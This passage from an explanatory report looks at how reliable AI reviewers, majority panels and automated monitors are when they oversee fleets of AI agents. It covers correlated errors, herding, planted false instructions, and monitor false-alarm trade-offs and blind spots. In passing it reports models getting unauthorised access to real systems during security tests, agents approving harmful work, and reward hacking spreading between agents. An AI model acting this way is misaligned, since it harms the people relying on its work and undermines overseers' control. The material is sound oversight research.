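This figure is not comparable with the ρ in the formula for false agreement, and it may overstate how similar the models' weaknesses are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two forecasters who sensibly gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a common weakness, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on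 average.

Spiro suggests that the models resemble one another because developers train them on much of the same text, use similar human feedback and build them on similar architectures, but the study could not separate these causes. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues indicates that using a different architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

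Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement in 15 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Pairs of models separately judged claims from five collections covering simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical inference and film reviews. To obtain each model's verdict, the researchers measured the probability it gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true, and they also trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the claim was true.

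To make the comparison fair, they adjusted the output verdicts to accept as many claims as the probes did. On average, two models' outputs then both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while two probes both accepted 9.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. In the formula, the chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Comparing two probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's mistakes, because both probes were wrong on the rest.

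These measurements require someone to know which claims are false, and a company that knew this would hardly need a reviewer. Gorbett and colleagues therefore devised a test that needs no answer key:

1. Pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one claim could be that 61 is smaller than 72, and its opposite that 61 is the larger number.
2. Ask each model about each claim separately.
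3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims.

In every pair counted, both models have accepted a false claim, regardless of which claim is false. The count is therefore a guaranteed minimum for false agreement, and the researchers call it the *consistency floor*. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the test proves that it is at least 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Its answers are consistent with each other, so they don't reveal the error. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no test of the verdicts alone can guarantee a higher minimum without extra assumptions.

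Models tend to answer "yes" too often, which makes contradictions common and makes the test look more effective than it is. After the researchers corrected for this, the test revealed 30% to 78% of the false agreement between outputs, depending on the collection. On the three hardest collections they could test this way, 8% to 37% of what two models' outputs both accepted was false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false.

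In the date example, the company could ask each model whether 03/04/2026 means 3 April and, separately, whether it means 4 March. This would expose models that answer yes to both. But it would miss models that always use the American format, since they would answer yes to 4 March and no to 3 April. The test is therefore weakest against the kind of consistent, shared interpretation that could make all 100 services fail. The guarantee also holds only if exactly one claim in each pair is true.

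Gorbett and colleagues also tried to pick out the false claims among those that two probes accepted. They trained a detector on examples with known answers and used it to rank the accepted claims by how suspicious they looked. When the claims came from the same collection as the training examples, 31% to 48% of the tenth ranked most suspicious were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random sample. The detector did much worse on a collection it had not seen in training, and for some pairs its ranking was worse than chance.

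A detector that used only one model's internal activity did as well as one that used both models'. A more accurate truth probe did better than either, so the researchers gained more from measuring one model's internal activity accurately than from comparing two models.

These findings all concern immediate yes-or-no answers about fixed claims. In a fleet, a reviewer usually judges text that a worker wrote, often with the worker's explanation, and may reason at length before answering. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's text. Longer reasoning might reduce these errors, but the study did not test that.

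### Another family or the most accurate model?

A company could choose a reviewer from a different model family from the workers', hoping that it will make mistakes on different cases, or it could choose the most accurate model available. Goel and colleagues' results support using a different family, while Gorbett and colleagues' results mostly support choosing the most accurate model.

In the latter study, the probes' errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26) than in pairs from the same family (0.36). Yet false agreement was nearly the same, at 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, the correlation was again lower across families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the researchers could infer little about a particular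 pair from its families.

Part of the explanation is that two families had only one model each, so those models could appear only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Leaving them out changed the results little. False agreement was 8.4% both within and across families with one type of probe, and 9.8% within and 8.9% across with the other.

Choosing models only for low correlation could increase the number of errors they share. On a set of reading questions, the models in the least correlated pair both accepted 12.8% of the false claims, while those in the best pair both accepted 6.3%. The less correlated models were also less accurate, which increased shared errors more than their variety reduced them.

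The reviewer's accuracy also limits how many errors can get past both models. If the reviewer is wrong on 1% of cases, both models can be wrong on at most 1%, however correlated their errors are. Using a reviewer from a different model family does not by itself guarantee such a limit.

But correlation matters more as models improve. Gorbett and colleagues' probes wrongly accepted roughly a fifth of the false claims, and at that error rate many errors coincide by chance. If two models each err on 20% of cases with a correlation of 0.3, they both err on 4% of cases by chance, and correlation adds another 4.8%. If each errs on only 2% with the same correlation, chance contributes 0.04% and correlation 0.59%, which is about 94% of the shared errors. The finding that variety hardly helps may therefore not hold for the much more accurate models that companies use in late 2026.

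The next table applies the correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 to the worker that misreads 10% of dates:

| Reviewer | Reviewer's error rate | Both wrong, per 10,000 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | 5% | 285 |
| Different family | 5% | 220 |
| Different family | 8% | 292 |
| Same family | 3% | 214 |

Switching to a reviewer from a different model family helps about as much here as cutting the reviewer's error rate from 5% to 3%. That advantage disappears if the new reviewer gets 8% of dates wrong.

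Choosing a reviewer is often harder for fleets, because their workers already run on the best model and the obvious reviewer is a copy of it. Gorbett and colleagues tested same-family pairs of different models, not copies, so their results may understate the risk of using a copy. Suppose a worker and its copy each misread 5% of 10,000 dates, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, while an outside model misreads 8%, with a correlation of 0.3 between its errors and the worker's. The copy would miss 405 of the worker's 500 errors, and the outside model would miss 217.

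The outsider would also wrongly reject 583 correct conversions, compared with 95 for the copy, which is about 2.6 extra false alarms for every extra error caught. This would be worthwhile if a wrong invoice costs much more than a second review, but not if workers often spoil correct changes when a reviewer rejects them.

The correlations in this example are assumptions, and a company should measure its own. It can run each candidate reviewer on dates whose meaning is certain and count how many of the worker's errors the reviewer also makes. If two candidates do equally well, it is sensible to choose one from a different model family than the worker's. A check that works in a different way, such as comparing dates with invoice numbers, would probably help more than either candidate.

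### Reviewers that favour similar models

When a reviewer marks finished work, shared errors can look like favouritism. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own output too highly. Goel and colleagues tested whether this extends to other models that resemble the judge. They had nine models, without an answer key, mark the written answers of 39 models. One judge, the largest Qwen model they used, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, at 51% to 41%.

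Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, and the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. But after the researchers accounted for accuracy, correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. Stopping models from judging their own work is therefore not enough to make the marking fair.

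A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as a worker marks that answer as correct, even if it has no preference for a familiar style. Kim, Garg and colleagues isolated this effect by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the key for marking the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge cannot mark a right answer as correct when its own answer is wrong. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not help, because the bias comes from the answers themselves.

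A reviewer that shares the workers' mistaken assumption can reject good work as well as approve bad work. Suppose 99 workers read 03/04 the American way, as 4 March, while one checks the billing records and correctly converts it to 3 April. A reviewer that also reads dates the American way would approve the 99 wrong changes and reject the right one.

### Shared tendencies

Copies of a model can also share a bias, such as answering "yes" too often, even when they have all the knowledge they need. Before Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the outputs, two models both accepted the same 30.2% of the false claims, more than twice the adjusted figure. A strong enough bias makes some shared errors unavoidable. If two models each accept 60% of a set of false claims, they must both be wrong on at least 20% of the set, however different they are in other ways. The forecasting models' tendency to answer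 "yes" may be a similar case. Developers can reduce this kind of bias by requiring more confidence before a model accepts a claim.

A tendency in how a model weighs its goals would be harder to correct. Suppose training has left a model too ready to put deadlines ahead of accuracy. A worker might know that the date 03/04 is ambiguous but hand in a guess to finish on time. A reviewer running on the same model might notice the guess and accept it for the same reason. Something similar happened in the consultancy and software teams that Shen and colleagues built from copies of one model, where agents approved harmful work even though they had the information to object. But the agents' narrow roles and deference to colleagues could also explain this.

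There is much less evidence for shared dispositions of this kind than for shared factual errors. A reviewer from another developer might help more here, since developers train their models to follow different principles, but none of these experiments tested that. Access to the billing records would give a reviewer the missing fact about a date but would not change how much weight the reviewer gives to a deadline.

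## Why agreement among many agents is weak evidence

Because one reviewer may share a worker's mistake, a company could ask nine reviewers and follow the majority. Nine acceptances are strong evidence only if each reviewer had a real chance of noticing what the others missed and none simply followed the rest.

### What Condorcet's theorem promises

The idea that many judges are more reliable than one goes back to a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose each voter chooses between two answers, is right more than half the time, and errs independently of the others. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If reviewers err independently and each reads 80% of ambiguous dates correctly, a majority of three is right 90% of the time, a majority of nine 98%, and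 a majority of 25 more than 99.9%.

By the same theorem, adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate when each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If each reviewer reads only 40% of dates of a certain kind correctly, a majority vote of nine gets 27% of them right. A model that reads most dates correctly may still misread nearly every date like 03/04, and for those dates extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

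### Why disagreement is useful

For numerical estimates, Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out how much a group gains from averaging. Let *y* be the true value, *f*ᵢ the estimate of member *i*, and *f̄* the average of all the estimates. Then

(*f̄* − *y*)² = average of (*f*ᵢ − *y*)² − average of (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*)²

The squared error of a group's average answer equals its members' average squared error minus their diversity, which is the average squared difference between their answers and the group average. This follows because each member's error is the group's error plus the difference between that member's answer and the group average. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero across members because those differences add up to zero.

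Suppose three agents estimate how many invoices contain an ambiguous date, and the true number is 100. If they answer 90, 110 and 130, their average squared error is 367 and their diversity is 267, so the group's squared error is 100. If they answer 120, 130 and 140, their average squared error is 967 but their diversity is only 67, so the group's squared error is 900. In the second case, the single answer of 120 is more accurate than the group's average.

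A company can measure the diversity of its agents' estimates without knowing the right answer, but it needs the right answer to measure their average error. When all the agents give the same estimate, diversity is zero and the group is exactly as wrong as each agent. The company can't tell from their agreement whether that error is large or small.

Votes are harder to analyse than averages, because the same amount of disagreement can help or hurt. Suppose three reviewers each judge ten changes, and each is right about six of them:

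| How the right verdicts overlap | Changes they disagree on | Changes the majority gets right |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right about the same six | 0 | 6 |
| All three are right about four, and only one is right about each of the others | 6 | 4 |
| Two are right about each of nine, and none about the tenth | 9 | 9 |

This panel does worse with some disagreement than with none, but much better when there is more. In *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) studied ten statistics for measuring diversity and ran four experiments on how they relate to an ensemble's accuracy. They found proven connections in some special cases, but doubted that the statistics help much in building real ensembles. A company should therefore measure how often its panel's majority is right rather than assume that a more varied panel is better.

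### How many votes nine judges are worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlation into an *effective number of votes*, the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a given panel. If *k* independent judges have errors with variance σ², their average error has variance σ²/*k*. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation φ, the variance of the average rises to σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. Independent judges would produce the same variance if their number were

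*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/φ and can't exceed it.

| Average correlation φ | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The third row comes from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges.

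All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would be expected to all fail on fewer than one. The models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with the 99.98% expected of independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, but a company that accepted every unanimous verdict would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

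Kohli repeated the test on another collection of sentence pairs (SNLI) and on two other tasks: choosing the more likely of two explanations (AlphaNLI) and choosing the better of two chatbot answers (RewardBench). The last column shows how accurate the majority would have been if the same judges had made their errors independently.

| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if independent |
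|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never did noticeably better than its best member. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone slightly improved the result on MNLI. Rewording the question or changing the order of the options left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges recovered very little of the lost accuracy. Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem either, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each combined judges from two different developers.

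The predictions for independent judges already allow for some questions being harder than others. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and on MNLI, differences in difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But models can find a question hard even when people agree on the answer, so the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described may still account for much of the rest.

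An average correlation can also understate how often a whole panel fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found that they all failed together on open-ended tasks 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied. Two panels with the same effective number of votes can therefore differ in how often they are unanimously wrong.

### Panels compared with a typical judge

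Panels looked better in earlier research that Kohli cites, a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges on six datasets. Kohli reconciles the two results by explaining that a panel beats its average member because it evens out individual quirks, but its weaker members can still outvote its best one.

In Kohli's figures, the nine judges were right about 67.5% of the MNLI pairs on average, and the least accurate scored 64.4%. The panel scored 72.0%, which is better than a judge picked at random would do on average. Finding the best judge requires questions with known answers, and the best judge can differ between datasets. A Qwen model came first on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first on SNLI. A company with no way to test its reviewers could reasonably use a small panel to avoid the risk of relying on a single bad one.

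A supervisor with a test set could probably do better by using it to pick the best model than by taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but was often outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

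### People's judgements and agents' work

Kohli estimates that panels of people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tests, about twice as many as the models. That comparison favours people because it treats the most common human answer as correct, so mistakes that most people share are not counted. Kohli also drew ten labels for each question from the pool of all 100 instead of following individual annotators, which ignores any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

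The same standard makes some of the models' errors debatable. Of the 51 MNLI questions that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity doesn't fully explain the overlap in errors. The nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

The figure of about two votes may be too high or too low for agents that check other agents' work, because that task differs from labelling sentences. A reviewer of code can run tests and look up records, and Kohli warns that errors may be less or more correlated in code review and other open-ended work. The judges included models as old as GPT-4o, and reviewers in late 2026 make fewer mistakes. But a fleet's reviewers are often copies of one model, which probably share more errors than nine models from seven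 families. The figure is therefore a good reason to measure how independent a panel's votes are, but a company can't assume it holds for its own panel.

### When the form of the answer makes agreement stronger

Agreement is better evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Two models that separately make mistakes in a long calculation will usually get different numbers, so a match suggests that both are right. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, expresses this with a simple formula. Let *s* be the chance that a model that errs gives the most tempting wrong answer. Then the chance that *M* models all agree on that answer is

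(chance that all *M* are wrong) × *s*ᴹ

Suppose all four members of a panel are wrong at the same time on 5% of problems. If *s* is 0.5, they agree on a wrong answer in only 0.3% of problems, and the other failures show up as disagreement. But if the reviewers can only accept or reject, each problem has only one possible wrong answer, so *s* is 1 and the panel is unanimously wrong on the full 5%.

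In Liu's experiment, a Qwen model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The most common answer was right for 36.7% of the problems. Four models from different families then solved each problem without seeing the others' work. Choosing the solution that matched their majority raised the score to 56.7%, the highest possible from choosing among the 12. The four models never all agreed on the same wrong answer on these problems, but they did 14.3% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question.

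The number of options can't be the only reason, because the figure was just 3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Still, the result suggests that the company could use reviewers better by, for example, asking each to work out the number of days until a payment is due before showing it the worker's answer. This would help less with the date 03/04/2026, which has only two possible readings.

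Copies of one model provide much weaker confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses runs by 53 participants in a university course, who put each question to a model 50 times. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 48% of all cases, so high agreement was hardly a better sign of correctness. The link between agreement and correctness was stronger for some smaller models and for competition mathematics, but it was never strong. GPT-4.1 is an old model and these questions were hard for it, so a current model would score much higher, but repeating a question would still mainly measure how consistent the model's answers are.

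### How sensible agents can all follow a wrong lead

The judges discussed so far worked separately. Gupta points out in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) that agents can also agree because they copied one another, or because the system keeps overwriting dissenting agents' views. A supervisor that sees only the final verdicts can't tell these cases apart.

Even careful agents can end up copying each other. Suppose 100 reviewers decide in turn how to read the company's dates. Each has one private clue, such as an old invoice, that points to the right reading 70% of the time, and each sees all the earlier verdicts. The first reviewer follows its clue. If the second has a matching clue, it gives the same verdict. Those two verdicts outweigh the third reviewer's single clue, so it sensibly agrees with them even if its clue points the other way. Every later reviewer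 does the same, so their clues have no effect on the verdicts.

If the first two reviewers disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two start afresh. A pair agrees on the right reading with probability 0.7² = 49% and on the wrong one with probability 0.3² = 9%. The group therefore ends up with the wrong reading in 9/(49 + 9), or about 16%, of cases. If each reviewer had voted in secret, following its own clue, the majority would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. The orchestrator might count nearly 100 matching verdicts that together contain only two clues' worth of evidence.

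Economists published models of such cascades in 1992. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models behave this way, using 13 models and 168,480 agents. Each agent saw the titles of 48 new songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents worked without information about the others. The rest belonged to separate groups of 720, in which each agent saw how many recommendations every song had already received. In half of these groups, the most recommended songs also came first in the list.

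For every model, the visible counts changed the results, and when the list was sorted, the choices of a group's first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Parallel groups of the same model often ended up with different favourites, although independent agents made very stable choices overall.

Hashemi and colleagues compared this with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. The models' choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgement as people's did when the list was unsorted, and four times as far when it was sorted. In 15 of the 16 human groups, later choices moved back towards the songs that people liked independently, but the models' choices did not consistently recover in this way.

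The experiment can't measure how often herding leads to error, because judgments about songs have no right answer. It also can't measure exactly how people and models differ, because the people heard music while the models read lyrics. Models that reason before answering herded much less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the sorted list. Newer models may well do better. But even a small pull towards earlier verdicts makes later verdicts weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

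### Majorities, leaders and group size

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026), four small open models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six simulated colleagues, and answered again. The colleagues gave no reasons. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the colleagues were split and 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous right answers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

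The title overstates this difference somewhat. In the split groups, three of the six colleagues gave the right answer, and the other three each chose a different wrong one. Making the group unanimously right therefore added three votes for the right answer, while making it unanimously wrong added at least five for a wrong one. The questions that models got wrong at first were probably also harder. The experiment does show that a bare majority can sway some models a lot in either direction. The Qwen model gave up 95.5% of its right answers when the group was unanimously wrong and corrected 98.2% of its wrong answers when the group was unanimously right. Gemma changed its answers far less in both cases.

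Status had a smaller effect. Labelling one colleague in a split group as a leader of some kind raised the share of right answers that agents abandoned from 15.6% to 20.6%. A false claim can spread much further when it reaches agents as part of their instructions. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions in six multi-agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent repeated the notice or relied on it, even where some agents were assigned to review the work.

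In two frameworks with a central agent, a planted error reached all the agents when it started at the centre. When it started with a worker, it reached only 10% of them in one framework and 16% in the other. False claims that arrived as ordinary messages, without official framing, mostly failed to spread. These results partly reflect obedience, since agents should normally follow their instructions.

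Agents can converge without any leader or evidence. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment by Flint, Aiello and colleagues in which agents met in random pairs and earned a reward for choosing the same word. Some groups settled on a word that their members disliked when they chose alone. Larger groups were more predictable, until nearly every run ended with the same word. That word was no better than the alternative, whereas in Condorcet's theorem a larger group approaches certainty about the truth. The case is extreme because the agents had a reason to match one another and none to be accurate, but a fleet that has to agree before it can finish gives its agents a similar incentive.

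### Wrong agreement in shared memory

Shared memory can preserve a wrong answer after the agents that produced it have finished. Gupta models a record with 16 entries, each of which gives either the right or the wrong version of the same fact. At each update, an agent reads three entries at random and replaces a random entry with the majority view. If *x* is the share of entries that are wrong, the chance that the agent writes the wrong version is

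3*x*² − 2*x*³

Suppose each agent updates one entry in a shared record by drawing three entries at random, with repeats allowed, and copying the majority answer. If 14 of the 16 entries contain the same error, the agent has a 96% chance of copying it. A single corrected entry will therefore probably not last, because later agents are likely to overwrite it with the error. Errors tend to spread when more than half of the entries are wrong and die out when fewer than half are.

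Suppose the company pauses the updates, checks entries at random against the original source and corrects any that are wrong. After nine checks, it can expect fewer than half of the entries to be wrong. But chance still matters near the halfway point, and some checks land on entries that are already right, so the company needs 23 checks for a 95% chance that the record eventually becomes fully correct. Checking each of the 16 entries once would take fewer checks, and looking up the fact once and overwriting every entry would be simpler still.

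The model's numbers depend on its agents having no evidence except the record. Gupta also collected 13,392 responses from two language models, which did not show a clear advantage for any particular timing of the checks. The practical lesson is narrower than the model's numbers suggest, which is that if 14 notes in a shared file put the month first, correcting only the one a reviewer happens to read may not be enough.

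Agreement among agents can be even weaker evidence when a record marks the work as approved. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), warnings about a colleague's improper shortcut worked before the system accepted the shortcut but largely failed afterwards.

### Discussion can improve answers and make agreement less informative

Despite these results, discussion among agents can be useful. In *Physics of Agents*, Zou (2026) reports on more than 10,000 groups of agents that exchanged messages and revised their opinions. On mathematics questions, discussion made the groups more accurate, and the agents with the right answer had the most influence. The debates Pitre and colleagues studied also corrected wrong majorities more often than they misled right ones.

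The kind of question probably explains part of the difference. An agent can check a mathematical argument for itself, but the colleagues in Qu et al.'s experiment offered only an answer. The model also matters. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some small models came to agree confidently on false claims through discussion, and that how the agents were connected had little effect on what the group concluded. It suggests having two copies of a model discuss claims known to be false before using the model in a larger group.

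Even discussion that doesn't lower a group's accuracy can destroy useful information. Suppose Kohli's nine judges had talked until they all adopted the majority's answer to every question. They would still have been right on 72.0% of the MNLI pairs. But before the discussion, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, and disagreement marked the 681 questions that most needed another look. Afterwards, every verdict would be unanimous, only 72.0% would be right, and disagreement could no longer be used to find the doubtful ones.

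A supervisor can keep some of that information by recording each agent's answer before the agents see one another's. Gong and colleagues found that answering first did not stop agents from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but the record would at least show that they had disagreed. The supervisor also needs to know what each agent examined. If 40 workers report that the old dates put the month first, they may have examined 40 services or all read the same note. One worker that found 25/12/2026 in its service's records would be better evidence about that service than all the workers that had only read the note.

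## Automated monitors and the problem of scale

If 40 workers rely on the same note, their finished work may not show that, but a monitor could have detected each of them opening it. Unlike a reviewer, though, a monitor has to search through everything the workers do, nearly all of which is harmless.

### What a monitor reads and when it acts

A monitor can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, as well as their commands, file accesses and messages. A command that converts 3,000 dates looks ordinary in a log, but the reasoning before it might include "the format isn't documented, so I'll assume the month comes first."

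A monitor also needs a description of the job, since deleting a table can be right in one job and disastrous in another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that run security tests on its models to tell the monitor which systems and actions are in scope.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from measures that block an action. The company built a blocking monitor after its models got into real computer systems during security tests. If a model tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

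A monitor that can block actions can stop a worker from deleting a customer table, but it has to decide quickly, using only what has happened so far. A monitor that reads the whole trace afterwards can connect an odd step with a later one, but too late to prevent the deletion. An alarm also needs someone or something with the power to act on it, which the security agent in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study lacked.

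*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main oversight of the agents that AI developers run internally. Developers often build these monitors from their own models, so a monitor may share a blind spot with the workers it watches.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose the company's fleet takes one million actions a day, and ten of them do harm. The monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average it catches 9.9 of the ten, but it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

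In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, the share of alarms that are real is

*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

The table keeps the detection rate at 99% and varies *f*.

| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
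| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

If a person needs three minutes to judge an alarm, reviewing the first monitor's alarms would take about 63 people working eight hours a day. Reviewing the third monitor's alarms would take one person five and a half hours a day. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more harmful action every ten days.

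A monitor that catches less can therefore be more useful. Suppose the company has time to read 100 alarms a day. If it picks them at random from the first monitor's 10,000, it will find a harmful action about once every ten days. Now suppose it adjusts the monitor to flag fewer actions, so that it catches only 80% of harmful actions but flags just 0.01% of harmless ones. The monitor then raises about 108 alarms a day, and the company will find about seven harmful actions by reading 100 of them. Most monitors give each action a score, and reading the highest scores first would narrow the gap between the two monitors, but only if the scores reliably separate real alarms from false ones.

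False alarms do even more harm when they stop the work. Suppose a worker needs 200 actions to convert its service, and a monitor ends the task at every alarm. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of actions, it will stop 87% of faultless workers before they finish. At a false alarm rate of 0.01%, it will stop only 2%.

Anthropic's search for cases like the ones in its security tests had a similar imbalance. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review. There are four known cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The other flags were not all mistakes, because a flag meant only that a transcript deserved another look, and one case can involve several transcripts. No company could have had people read all 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic used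 its own models for much of the work.

### A second AI to sort the alarms

Suppose a second AI examines each of the 10,000 alarms more closely, using the worker's instructions and the surrounding actions. It keeps 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones. People then receive about 209 alarms a day, of which nine are real. They can read these in ten and a half hours, compared with 500 hours for all 10,000.

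The second AI cannot recover harmful actions that the monitor missed, and it wrongly dismisses some that the monitor flagged. A harmful action reaches a person only if the monitor flags it and the second AI keeps the flag, so together they catch 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, of harmful actions. They miss about 11 in 100, compared with one in 100 for the monitor alone. The second AI may still be worth using, because without it nobody would have read most of the 10,000 alarms.

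The company could instead let the second AI watch every action and raise alarms itself. A harmful action would then escape only if both AIs missed it. If the first misses 1% of harmful actions and the second misses 10%, and their misses are independent, only 0.1% escape. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for false agreement gives almost 1%, so the second AI would catch hardly anything that the first had missed. The company would also have to handle false alarms from both.

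When the second AI only sorts the monitor's alarms, errors the two share cause harm by leaving too many false alarms for people to read. If both run on the same model, the second AI may flag the same harmless commands as the monitor. If it kept half of the false alarms instead of 2%, people would have to read 5,000 a day rather than 200.

People's mistakes reduce the detection rate further. In the example, a person who dismissed all 209 alarms without reading them would be right about 96% of them. If people wrongly dismiss a fifth of the real alarms, the share of harmful actions that get a response falls from 89% to 71%.

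Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faults in some training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise and earn rewards. The company found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of these flags as false, which kept the faulty environments in use longer than they should have been. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. Anthropic does not report how often reviewers made this mistake or why, so it is unclear whether the number of flags was the cause.

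### Does a repeated mistake get noticed?

A monitor watching a fleet often has more than one chance to catch a mistake. If a bad instruction leads 20 workers to run the same harmful command, the monitor needs to flag only one of them for the company to find the other 19.

When 20 workers make the same mistake, the monitor has 20 chances to catch it, but how much this helps depends on why the monitor misses things. If it misses 10% of harmful actions purely at random, the chance that it misses the same mistake twice is 1%, and the chance that it misses all 20 is practically zero. Suppose instead that it always detects nine-tenths of the kinds of mistake and never detects the rest. It still catches 90% of single mistakes, but if the 20 workers all make a kind of mistake it can't detect, it misses every one. Repetition doesn't raise the chance of detecting a given kind of mistake above 90%.

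Real monitors probably fall in between. If *b* is the share of kinds that a monitor can't recognise and *r* is its chance of missing any other mistake, it notices a mistake that *k* workers make with probability

(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*ᵏ)

The middle column of the table shows a monitor that always misses 5% of the kinds of mistakes and misses about 5% of other mistakes at random.

| Workers that make the mistake | Misses 10% at random | Some of each | Blind to 10% of kinds |
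|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 94.7% | 90% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 95% | 90% |
| 20 | Practically 100% | 95% | 90% |

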